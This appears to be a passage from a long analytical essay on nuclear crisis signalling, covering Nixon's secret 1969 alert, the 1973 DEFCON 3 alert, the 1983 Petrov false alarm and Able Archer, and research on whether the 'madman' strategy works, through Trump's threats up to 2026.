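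China's progress with nuclear weapons may have made an early strike more tempting. It carried out its first underground nuclear test on 22 September, and Kissinger told Nixon that the test's real significance was the technical progress behind it. Days later, Kissinger reported that the Soviets had tested an intercontinental missile with three re-entry vehicles. Nixon wrote in the margin, "We'd better keep a close eye on this," according to the Office of the Historian.

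Chinese leaders expected a Soviet attack on 1 October, their National Day. When none came, they expected one on 20 October, when the talks were due to start. Mao Zedong left Beijing for Wuhan, and his deputy, Lin Biao, ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 vessels to scatter from their bases, as O'Neill reports in *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes this as the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert.

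China would probably have done most of this without Nixon. But his alert added American bombers and warships to a crisis between two other nuclear powers, and none of Haig's criteria for choosing the measures concerned China. A Soviet officer who saw China and the United States raise their readiness in the same week might have wondered whether they were acting together. There is no evidence that anyone in Moscow did think so, but the suspicion would have been reasonable and dangerous.

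### The meeting of 20 October

Nixon met Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, on the day the border talks opened. Dobrynin had asked for the meeting, and Kissinger hoped this meant a "big break" on Vietnam, according to Burr and Kimball. Kissinger had told Laird on 18 October that there might be "a little payoff" from the alert. On the morning of the meeting, according to the State Department's notes to Wheeler's memorandum, he told Rockefeller that it had "gotten down to producing little twitches" and "it would be sheer gold if we could get away with it".

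Dobrynin told Nixon that Moscow had agreed to begin talks in November on limiting nuclear arms. Nixon complained that the Soviets had done nothing to help end the Vietnam War. Burr and Kimball conclude that the alert had no effect on Moscow's Vietnam policy or on Hanoi's position in the Paris talks.

Kissinger's hopes show that the sender of a signal can also misread a crisis. He knew about the alert and wanted it to work, so the Soviet ambassador's request for a meeting looked to him like a result of it. But Moscow had other reasons to want a meeting, including the arms talks.

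### Vietnam or China?

The State Department's historians have tried to establish what the alert was for, with access to Nixon's papers, the Joint Chiefs' files and the records of Kissinger's conversations with Dobrynin. *Sources*, the Office of the Historian's guide to the archives behind their volume on national security policy, calls the alert "a special documentary challenge". The volume offers "no definitive explanation", as the Federation of American Scientists reported. It sets out two possibilities. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to believe that he was ready to attack North Vietnam with nuclear weapons, so that it would press Hanoi to negotiate, or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China.

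The evidence that the alert was about Vietnam comes mostly from 1969 itself. Haldeman wrote in his diary on 17 October that Kissinger had "signal-type activity going around the world to try to jar Soviets + NVN", meaning North Vietnam. Kissinger's instructions for the alert named 1 November, Nixon's deadline for Hanoi, and the plan for attacking North Vietnam had included a nuclear alert since the summer. Burr and Kimball note that the DIA's reports on Soviet reactions are among the Vietnam papers in Nixon's files, which also suggests a link to the war.

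The idea of frightening Moscow over Vietnam was also months old by October. In March, Kissinger had sent Nixon a paper arguing that Washington had to make the Soviets fear that it was running out of patience and "may get out of control". One of the measures, following Soviet merchant ships to Haiphong, is hard to explain as anything but a signal about Vietnam, since it made little sense as a way to protect China.

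The evidence that the alert was about China depends more on what Nixon and Kissinger said afterwards. In a 1985 interview with *Time*, Nixon recalled Kissinger asking whether the United States could let the Soviets destroy China's nuclear forces, and said, "We had to let the Soviets know we would not tolerate that." Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" to show Moscow that it cared about the threats to China. The State Department's historians think this may be an indirect reference to the alert, but the phrase could also refer to a speech or a diplomatic message.

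Some evidence from 1969 supports the China explanation, which HistoryNet calls a prominent theory among historians. American intelligence reported that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and the White House took the reports seriously. The reports show that Nixon had a reason to warn Moscow about China, but not that he ordered this alert to do it. While the alert was still going on, Haldeman connected it with North Vietnam in his diary.

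The later recollections also deserve some suspicion. By 1985 Nixon's opening to China was his most admired achievement, and his attempt to frighten Hanoi in 1969 had failed, so an alert meant to protect China reflected better on him. He didn't necessarily invent that explanation. He may have had both aims, or have seen a use for the alert in the China crisis after he ordered it. But on the present evidence, Vietnam is the more likely main purpose.

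### The supposed threat to 130 Soviet cities

In a more dramatic version of the China story, Kissinger tells Dobrynin that the United States will launch nuclear missiles at 130 Soviet cities as soon as the Soviets fire on China, and the threat persuades Moscow to call off its attack.

The claim comes from 2010 articles by the Chinese historian Liu Chenshan in *Historical Reference*, a magazine belonging to the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. O'Neill and the American Foreign Policy Council both summarised the magazine's account, and both call Kissinger secretary of state, a post he did not hold until 1973. Britain's *Daily Telegraph* also covered the account, but none of these reports adds independent evidence for it.

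According to the *Telegraph* report reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *Report Claims Nixon Prevented Soviet Nuclear Attack On China In 1969*, Liu quoted the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as telling Leonid Brezhnev on 15 October that the Americans had "detailed plans" for nuclear war if the Soviets attacked China. Dobrynin supposedly told Brezhnev the same day, "The Americans have betrayed us."

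These documents would be remarkable evidence if anyone could produce them. A forum user, bhramos, posted a fuller text of the *Telegraph* report in *USSR planned nuclear attack on China*. It adds that Liu expected other scholars to contest his account and that it was unclear whether he had used state archives. Some observers took his publication in an official magazine as a sign that he had, but this is weak support because a party magazine may print a story for reasons that have little to do with archives.

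The American records are a bigger problem for Liu's account. The State Department's historians used Kissinger's memoranda of his talks with Dobrynin but found no definitive explanation for the alert. A record of a threat to destroy 130 cities would have largely settled the question. Kissinger could have made such a threat without writing it down, but he and Nixon would also have had to leave it out of their later accounts. One commenter at Outside the Beltway asked why Nixon, who worked hard on his reputation as a foreign policy genius, would have kept this success to himself.

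Other writers doubt the story for different reasons. Lawyers, Guns & Money, an American blog, pointed out that the Soviets could have raised with Washington the idea of an attack without having decided to carry it out. Theatrum Belli's *Le conflit sino-soviétique de 1969*, a French study of the crisis, accepts that limited Soviet nuclear strikes were a real risk but denies that an American "threat" made Moscow back down.

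### Could uncertainty have restrained Moscow anyway?

Wheeler ran the alert without knowing its objectives, and historians with access to the files still disagree about what they were. Soviet leaders would have had trouble working them out too. Suppose they thought Nixon was as likely to be preparing to escalate in Vietnam as to be warning them about China. Armed bombers over Alaska would fit either explanation about equally well, so seeing them should not have changed those odds.

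Moscow had some clues that Wheeler lacked. Dobrynin had heard Nixon's message about the train leaving the station, and the Soviet merchant crews could see that an American destroyer was following them towards Haiphong. Soviet leaders may therefore have guessed that the alert concerned Vietnam. But they would not have known how much pressure on Hanoi would satisfy Nixon, or whether they could exert it. The alert ended on 30 October even though they had given Nixon nothing.

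A defender of Nixon could reply that the alert could have restrained Moscow even if Moscow did not understand it. This is more plausible for China than for Vietnam. The Soviets had to work out what Nixon wanted in Vietnam and then do it, whereas they only had to refrain from attacking China, and a general sense that the Americans were tense might have been enough for that. Kissinger later wrote in *On China* that the Soviets had been closer to a pre-emptive attack than he had realised, and that uncertainty about how the United States would react was a main reason they held back.

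Kissinger may be right about the uncertainty, but the alert need not have caused it. A Soviet diplomat was raising the subject with Americans in August, nearly two months before the alert began. Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September, and the two governments had agreed to hold border talks before SAC stopped its training flights on 13 October. The worst of the danger may have passed by then, even if Chinese leaders did not believe it. Records of Soviet leaders discussing the American alert and then deciding against a strike would change this judgement, but none have been found.

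The Soviet threats against China better illustrate the effect of uncertainty. Chinese leaders could not tell whether Moscow would really attack, but they knew it wanted them to negotiate, and in October they did. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the Soviet overtures had convinced them that the nuclear threats were credible. Although the threats apparently succeeded, they also led China to scatter its forces and put its nuclear weapons on full alert, which made an accident or a false alarm more likely.

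Sagan and Suri judged Nixon's alert ineffective and dangerous. They treated it as a signal about Vietnam, and on that reading the evidence supports them. If Nixon was thinking of China, he got the outcome he wanted, but no good evidence shows that the alert produced it. Sagan and Suri's larger worry was that new nuclear states might try to use their arsenals in the same way.

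## The alert of 1973 and the war scare of 1983

In October 1969 Nixon made a deliberate threat and kept its purpose secret, so it is hard to tell how much of the danger came from the threat and how much from the secrecy. Two later episodes make these easier to separate. In October 1973 the United States raised its alert level and sent Moscow a letter about the dispute on the same night. In November 1983 NATO made no threat, but Soviet air units went on an unusual alert around the time of NATO's annual nuclear war exercise. Historians still disagree about how frightened Moscow was.

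### The alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli-held territory on 6 October 1973. Israel recovered after early losses, and on 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon demanding that the United States restrain Israel. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, took the letter to mean that Soviet forces might intervene on their own.

Kissinger tried to reach Nixon at 9:50 that evening, but Haig said the president had gone to bed and refused to wake him. The National Security Council met without Nixon and at about 11:30 p.m. decided to put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, a high state of peacetime readiness. It also drafted a message to Brezhnev in Nixon's name. NATO governments complained afterwards that nobody had warned them, according to documents at the National Security Archive.

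The best account of the Soviet side comes from Victor Israelyan, a department head in the Soviet Foreign Ministry. He was one of four officials who took notes and drafted letters at the wartime meetings of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He described the Soviet response in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. His book *Inside the Kremlin During the Yom Kippur War* (1995) draws on notes and documents he had kept.

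Soviet intelligence reported the move to DEFCON 3 almost at once, though Kissinger and his colleagues had doubted that Soviet leaders would notice it quickly enough. The Politburo met at 11:30 a.m. Moscow time, about five hours after the decision in Washington. Brezhnev was indignant. He thought his letter had stressed joint Soviet-American action, and asked how the Americans had got the idea that he was threatening them.

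Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said the Soviet Union should have answered mobilisation with mobilisation. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men and send troops to occupy the Golan Heights. Most of the other Politburo members were unwilling to risk a large war. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, warned that sending troops would mean a confrontation with the United States, and Kosygin did not believe the Americans would start a war. Brezhnev suggested making no response to the alert. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said. Most of the Politburo liked the idea, and Brezhnev sent Nixon a calm reply.

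Israelyan thinks the Soviet Union held back mainly because it was not ready to fight. The general staff had not planned to intervene, and the Politburo had never approved it. Moscow was also about to host a peace congress with more than 3,000 delegates, which a military display would have spoiled. In his view, the main effect of the American alert was to delay Brezhnev's speech to the congress by a day. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), a study released by the U.S. Department of Defense, likewise calls the American signalling useless and irrelevant.

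The alert may have helped the cautious members of the Politburo win the argument against sending troops, though they would probably have won anyway. Grechko proposed sending troops, and Brezhnev himself asked the Politburo to consider stationing a naval force off Tel Aviv, according to a Daily Alert summary of an article by the historian Sergey Radchenko. Gromyko opposed sending troops because it risked a clash with the United States, and the alert made that risk hard to ignore. But Grechko conceded that the army was not ready, and Kosygin had plainly discounted the threat. The alert also gave Andropov and Grechko a reason to propose a military response.

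Sending a letter did not clear up every misunderstanding. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, writes that Washington was also reacting to intelligence about a Soviet ship carrying nuclear cargo to Egypt, which might explain why Brezhnev could not see what the alert had to do with his letter. Radchenko attributes the confrontation to bad crisis management, not to a Soviet plan to undermine American influence. Still, the Politburo knew which war the alert concerned and which Soviet move Washington feared, whereas in 1969 it had to guess at both.

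Brezhnev wrongly blamed the 1973 alert on Nixon's nerves, when Nixon had slept through the decision. The madman strategy relies on a rival drawing this kind of conclusion about a leader's temper. Brezhnev responded by waiting for Nixon to calm down. He could wait because he had no invasion under way to call off.

Repeated alerts might also become less effective, and the 1973 alert was Nixon's second in four years. The Politburo's calm fits that idea but is weak evidence for it, because nobody at the meeting mentions 1969 in Israelyan's newspaper account.

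### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

By 1983 Andropov led the Soviet Union and relations with Washington were very poor. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board after it strayed into Soviet airspace. NATO was preparing to install new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet commanders feared these could strike with very little warning.

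On the night of 26 September, a computer processing data from Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the satellite's picture did not show a launch, and Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. An investigation later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

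Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, draws three further reasons from Petrov's own account. Petrov thought that the United States was unlikely to attack out of the blue, even at a tense time, and that a real attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles. The satellite system had also been in service for less than a year and was not yet reliable.

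Podvig concludes that Petrov's report helped but that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. By his account, the alarm had apparently already travelled automatically up to the General Staff before Petrov gave his assessment. Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would first have had to arrange a conference call with the country's leaders. They could then have issued a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch any missiles. Normally they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering retaliation. In the popular version of the story, which *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) roughly follows, Petrov kept the warning to himself and prevented a nuclear war.

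A deliberate alert could have made the same alarm more dangerous. Petrov could dismiss a sudden attack as false partly because Soviet officers expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. If the alarm had come while American bombers were on alert and fleets had gone silent, as in October 1969, that reason for doubt would have been much weaker. He would still have had other reasons, including the small number of missiles reported.

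Soviet officers had also learned to distrust their machines. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting official without telling headquarters. The program simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The command cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In another case from the 1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

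This suspicion was a useful safeguard, but it came from years of faults. Officers might question a more reliable system less because of automation bias. Messmer adds that artificial intelligence for early warning would have little real data from nuclear crises to learn from. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that a machine in Petrov's place might have recommended retaliation, since Soviet doctrine probably required an immediate response. Podvig describes a different doctrine, so a machine trained on the actual procedure might also have waited.

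### Able Archer and the Soviet alert

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, a command post exercise like High Heels in 1969, to rehearse the procedures for using nuclear weapons. It ended the larger annual exercise series Autumn Forge. In the Able Archer script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded first with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe. When these failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out attack.

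Some details of the exercise might have looked odd to an outsider. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, list a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe earlier in the series of exercises, new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and slips of the tongue in which participants called B-52 flights "strikes". Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. But the White House kept President Ronald Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

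The Soviet air force reacted more strongly than in earlier years. In a memorandum posted by the National Security Archive, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, reported that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on 2 November. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and have it ready within 30 minutes. If the order covered the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

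One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading weapons they had never loaded before. According to a further report that arrived in December, the alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

Soviet units facing central Europe had stopped flying, as American bombers had in 1969. American intelligence took about a week to notice. The pause ran through a weekend and into the 7 November holiday marking the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, so analysts had an innocent explanation for each day without flights.

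Perroots's commander asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces in response. Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence was thin. Several days later, the Soviet units returned to normal. Perroots later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known in November what he learned afterwards. More information might have led him to recommend an American alert, which Soviet officers could have taken as confirmation of their fears.

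### VRYAN and the search for warning signs

Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack before Able Archer. The KGB called the effort RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN when the name included the word for "surprise". It told officers abroad to watch for signs of preparation for war. An East German list of such signs from November 1984 included full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, large blood drives, museums closing to move their treasures and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers.

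The KGB also worked on a computer model of the balance of power, which used about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. It was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when their relative strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. The main American account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. As Jones and colleagues recount from the review, the model calculated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power by 1984.

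The KGB's analysts estimated relative strength, which does not show whether anyone is planning an attack. They inferred the risk of an attack from it by assuming that the United States might be inclined to attack once it had decisive superiority. If that assumption was wrong, they could have got all 40,000 factors right and still produced a false warning.

Reporting from abroad had a different bias. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort an estimate. Suppose headquarters puts the chance that an attack is being prepared at 1% and watches ten unrelated indicators. Each appears 60% of the time if an attack is coming and 20% of the time if not. In peacetime, about two of the ten will appear by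 chance.

An analyst who hears about all ten indicators should be reassured. Each indicator that is present triples the odds of an attack and each absent one halves them, so two present and eight absent reduce the chance to about 0.04%. If officers report only the two they saw, and the analyst treats their silence about the other eight as no information, the analyst's estimate rises to about 8%, which is about 200 times too high even though nobody has lied.

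The results could then create demand for more reports. American intelligence analysts suggested in 1988 that the model's output may have added to the urgency at KGB headquarters. Gordievsky thought that reports his station sent in the summer of 1983 might have increased the alarm, although he never believed an attack was coming.

The effect of any of this on Soviet leaders is less certain. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the Board as saying the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the model during the scare. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from across the Soviet bloc and found that RYaN was barely under way. The project belonged to a KGB research institute, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German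 colleagues that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, considered it a waste of time.

Miles's documents are better evidence about the computer than the Board's second-hand reports, and they make it unlikely that the computer's calculations drove Soviet decisions in November 1983. They are less decisive about whether human reporting did. The KGB had sent instructions and lists of indicators to some foreign stations by February 1983, and selective reports can alarm a reader even if no computer processes them.

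### How serious was the scare?

Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their talk of one was propaganda. The Board disagreed in 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It concluded that the Soviet fear of war was probably genuine and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without meaning to.

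The Board criticized, in part, how analysts handled uncertainty. The Soviet measures might have been propaganda, a by-product of a power struggle in the Kremlin, or preparations by people who feared an American attack. The Board wanted analysts to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm could result from wrongly rejecting it. Even if fear was the least likely explanation, mistaking it for propaganda could have led NATO to act provocatively. This is a good argument for caution during a crisis, but it does not help establish whether the fear was real.

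Miles argues that it mostly was not, at least during Able Archer. Soviet-bloc officials had seen the exercise in earlier years and knew the outline of the script in advance. An East German military report from the time explained that the nuclear part reflected the aims of the exercise and not NATO's view of the world. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real order. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day on which, by Miles's account, the script moved to nuclear weapons. Commanders who expected an attack under cover of the exercise would probably not have ended the alert that day.

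The Politburo's behaviour supports Miles too. It had held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came up. Andropov was gravely ill and might have discussed it from his sickbed, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits.

This case has gaps. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and former Soviet officials had reasons to deny having panicked. The air force alert also needs explaining. Miles treats it as an ordinary response to large NATO manoeuvres and notes that missile crews were told to be more watchful because of the November holiday. The timing is disputed too. Miles dates the exercise to 7–11 November, which would mean that the Soviet alert began five days before it, while Perroots remembered a start on 3 November. A letter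 to the journal *Survival*, in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017), rejects a third start date, 2 November.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating several fears as one. A CIA historical study (1997) found that the view that the war scare was genuine was closer to the truth, but it described Soviet anxiety throughout the early 1980s. Andropov told the East Germans in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He could have feared American superiority for years without expecting an attack in any particular week.

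There is good evidence that Soviet leaders had this longer-term fear and that some air units took unusual precautions in November 1983, but little evidence that the leadership considered striking first. On Perroots's advice, American forces did not take similar precautions. If they had, armed aircraft on both sides would have been waiting for the other to move, and a local misunderstanding could still have been dangerous.

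In *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) accepts Miles's argument but doubts that Able Archer was a hard test of whether nuclear rivals can stay calm, because Soviet observers had watched the same exercise many times. He thinks the September false alarm may reveal more. He also points out that the belief in a near miss itself helped persuade Reagan to seek better relations with Moscow. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, played this down in 1988 and said that Reagan had always planned to return to diplomacy in his second term.

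### A letter in one crisis and none in the other

Brezhnev could ignore the 1973 alert and still address the dispute, because he had a letter to answer. The letter probably did more than the alert to keep the crisis under control. It also gave both governments a chance to correct each other, though they only partly used it.

In 1983 NATO was not demanding anything from the Soviet Union, so it had no obvious reason to write to Soviet leaders, and Soviet commanders, if they were frightened, could not have removed the threat by giving way. NATO officers considered the Able Archer exercise routine, which made it harder for them to imagine that anyone might be afraid of it.

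As a modest remedy, Perroots proposed moving the exercise away from the 7 November holiday. Soviet aircraft usually stayed on the ground then, and American analysts had no good way to tell whether this was because of the holiday or in preparation for war.

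## Does a reputation for unpredictability pay? The record from Nixon to Trump

Brezhnev attributed the 1973 alert to Nixon's nerves and waited for him to calm down. Another leader might have been frightened into conceding, so political scientists have compared many leaders and disputes to see whether seeming mad usually helps. It mostly doesn't, though it may help a leader whose extreme demands seem limited to one issue, or one whose country is the weaker side. Several of Donald Trump's threats since 2017 were followed by talks, but it is hard to show that unpredictability caused the talks, and the targets made few lasting concessions.

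### The case for keeping rivals guessing

A rival who knows what will trigger a response can safely do anything short of that. A government that announces it would fight over an invasion but not a blockade has told its rival that a blockade is safe. A rival who can't tell where the limit lies, or who thinks the leader might overreact, has to stop earlier.

Unpredictability may also make threats more believable when no sensible leader would carry them out, as Ellsberg argued. McManus cites some support from psychological experiments, in which negotiators who showed anger or swung between moods won larger concessions. Acharya and Grillo built a mathematical model of bargaining in which one side might be crazy, and found that a rational leader can sometimes do better by pretending to be crazy.

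Defenders can also argue that failures are easier to count than successes. A rival who decides not to challenge an erratic leader leaves no crisis for historians to study. A fair test therefore has to include years without a crisis as well as the famous confrontations.

### Why the kind of madness matters

McManus thinks people have argued about the madman theory without saying what they mean by madness. Like Ellsberg, she separates leaders who calculate sensibly but want extreme things from leaders who don't weigh the consequences. She also separates madness that rivals see as limited to certain issues or provocations from madness they see as part of the leader's character, which gives four kinds of perceived madness. Bargaining depends on what the rival believes, whether or not the leader is really mad.

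| How the rival sees the leader | What the rival expects if he gives in | McManus's prediction | Her case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme aims on one issue | Peace, because the leader has what he wanted | Helpful | Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 |
| Loses his temper when provoked | Peace, as long as nobody provokes him again | Possibly helpful | Khrushchev over Berlin |
| Extreme aims on everything | More demands | Harmful | Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush |
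| Erratic even without provocation | Much the same risk of attack as before | Harmful | Muammar Gaddafi against Ronald Reagan |

The Sudetenland was a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. British officials called Hitler a madman in private, but after meeting him the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus argues that Britain gave way because officials believed, or at least hoped, that Hitler's extreme aims stopped at uniting Germans. Hitler could exploit that belief only until March 1939, when he proved it wrong by occupying Prague. Britain then promised to defend Poland.

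McManus presents the four cases as a check on whether her theory is plausible. They can't show much more than that, because the leaders differed in power as well as in reputation. Saddam and Gaddafi both faced a far stronger United States and might have fared just as badly if everyone had thought them sane.

Nixon was aiming for one of the more promising kinds. He wanted to seem to have reached his limit over Vietnam, which implied that a settlement there would calm him. If McManus is right, Nixon's idea was less flawed than its execution, because the 1969 alert gave Moscow little reason to connect the bombers with any particular demand.

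### The assurance problem

Schelling saw that a threat works only if yielding ends the danger, and an erratic leader has trouble promising that it will. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, illustrate this with an example from the political scientist Reid Pauly. It makes sense to stop when a police officer says, "Stop or I'll shoot," but much less sense if she says that she may shoot anyway.

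Suppose, as before, that the target loses 10 by yielding and 1,000 in a war. A fairly calm leader poses a 2% risk of war if the target refuses and almost none if it yields. The target's expected loss is 20 if it refuses and 10 if it yields, so it yields. An erratic leader is three times as dangerous to defy, with a 6% risk of war if the target refuses, but still poses a 5.5% risk if it yields. The expected loss is then 60 from refusing and about 64 from yielding, so the target refuses.

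Leaders with extreme aims on every issue create another version of the problem. If the target expects nine more demands of the same size, giving in to the first means eventually losing 100. It will then prefer to yield only if it sees a risk of war above 10%. It may even decide to fight at once, before concessions weaken it. The assurance problem can therefore make the threat less effective and the crisis more dangerous.

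### What happened across many disputes

McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested the theory on a much larger set of cases. She scored leaders' reputations for madness from how news reports described them, and classed the reputations as strong or slight. She used each leader's score from the previous year, so that a dispute could not create the reputation meant to explain it.

She tested deterrence first, by checking whether one leader started a dispute with another by threatening, displaying or using force. The data cover 62,384 observations, each a pair of leaders in a particular year. They include years without disputes, when an erratic leader might have been deterring opponents.

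Leaders with strong reputations for madness attracted more disputes. McManus's estimates imply that a pair of countries with the average yearly dispute risk of 0.7% would face a risk of about 6% if the potential target's leader had a strong reputation for madness, and about 1.1% if the reputation were slight. The result for strong reputations held when she changed the cutoff for "strong", left out American news sources, or compared only leaders in similar circumstances. Leaders who seem mad may differ from others in ways that no data set records, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals leave them alone.

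The second test looked at 759 disputes that had already begun. McManus asked whether the other side responded with a military move of its own, which would suggest that it was not intimidated. It did so 42% of the time on average, but her estimates imply a rate of about 59% when the leader who started the dispute has a strong reputation for madness.

This second result is less certain, because only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with such a leader. The effect also disappears when McManus keeps only disputes in which a state wanted to change the status quo, which are the ones most like Nixon's attempt to coerce Hanoi. Her data give little reason to think a strong reputation helps in a crisis, but they don't firmly establish that it hurts.

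A slight reputation for madness did help leaders of weaker countries. McManus had miscoded relative military strength, and correcting the error changed her findings on who benefits. In the corrected results, targets were less likely to fight back against a leader with this reputation if the leader's country held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military capabilities. The assurance problem may explain this, since a weak country is less able to make further demands after its target gives in. The result is discouraging for an American president, who nearly always leads the stronger side.

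### Gains abroad and costs at home

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) is more favourable to the theory. Schwartz ran five survey experiments, giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario and comparing their answers. This avoids a weakness of the historical data, because the researcher decides which imaginary leader seems mad. He found that perceived madness brought limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, and significant disadvantages at home.

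The experiments show that the mechanism can work on people's judgement, but they are weaker evidence that it would work on a government. Survey respondents don't face the consequences of a wrong guess, and they have no intelligence service or twenty years of experience with the leader.

Disapproval at home can also weaken the threat. According to Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, voters value competence and tend to disapprove of a leader who seems crazy. Foreign governments can see this disapproval and may conclude that he won't be able to keep the policy up. Nixon avoided this problem by hiding his strategy from the public. A leader could also make a threat believable without seeming mad by having a computer carry it out, an approach Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) have studied.

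### North Korea, 2017–18

Trump said in a 2016 campaign speech quoted by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, "We must as a nation be more unpredictable."

In July 2017 North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles. Trump warned in August that further threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". North Korea responded by announcing a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with major military bases, but its leader, Kim Jong-un, put the plan off about a week later. In September Trump told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea.

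The delay is probably the best evidence that Trump's threats restrained Kim, although Kim may never have meant to carry out the plan. He then fired two missiles over Japan and conducted his largest nuclear test. In November he tested a missile that appeared able to reach the whole American mainland.

The following year Kim suspended his nuclear and long-range missile tests and met Trump in Singapore. McManus records that in February 2019 Trump said people had called his approach "crazy" but that it had brought North Korea into negotiations. A year earlier Trump had joked at a dinner that the risk of dealing with a madman was Kim's problem, "not mine".

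The timing fits another explanation at least as well. Kim had declared his nuclear force complete after the November test, so he could stop testing and bargain from a stronger position. Sanctions had also tightened, and South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, was using the Winter Olympics to open talks. The threats may have helped indirectly by giving Moon a reason to hurry, since a war would have devastated South Korea. But a second summit, in Hanoi, collapsed at the end of February 2019, and North Korea kept its weapons.

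### Two submarines, August 2025

In the summer of 2025 Trump was pressing Russia to accept a ceasefire in Ukraine and had shortened his deadline. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who was now deputy head of the country's Security Council, called each ultimatum a step towards war and alluded to Russia's semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He didn't say where the submarines were going, or whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

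The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played this down, saying that American submarines were on combat duty anyway. He added that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric. Trump's envoy met Vladimir Putin in Moscow on 6 August, and the two presidents met in Alaska on 15 August, but Russia did not agree to a ceasefire.

The announcement was a weak signal. In 1969 the Pentagon expected Soviet observers to see submarines leaving port, but Moscow had no obvious way to check whether Trump had moved any submarines. The United States always keeps some missile submarines at sea, and two more would hardly alter the threat to Russia. Trump also attached no specific demand to the order. The deadline, the threat of sanctions and Putin's own interest in a summit more easily explain the meetings that followed.

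### Iran, April 2026

The clearest military case of 2026 came during a war. The United States and Israel had been bombing Iran since 28 February, and Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. Trump gave Iran until 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April to end the blockade. He threatened to destroy every bridge and power plant in the country if it did not, according to *Trump Threatens to Kill ‘A Whole Civilization’ Over Strait of Hormuz Closure* (Hafezi and Hunnicutt, 2026).

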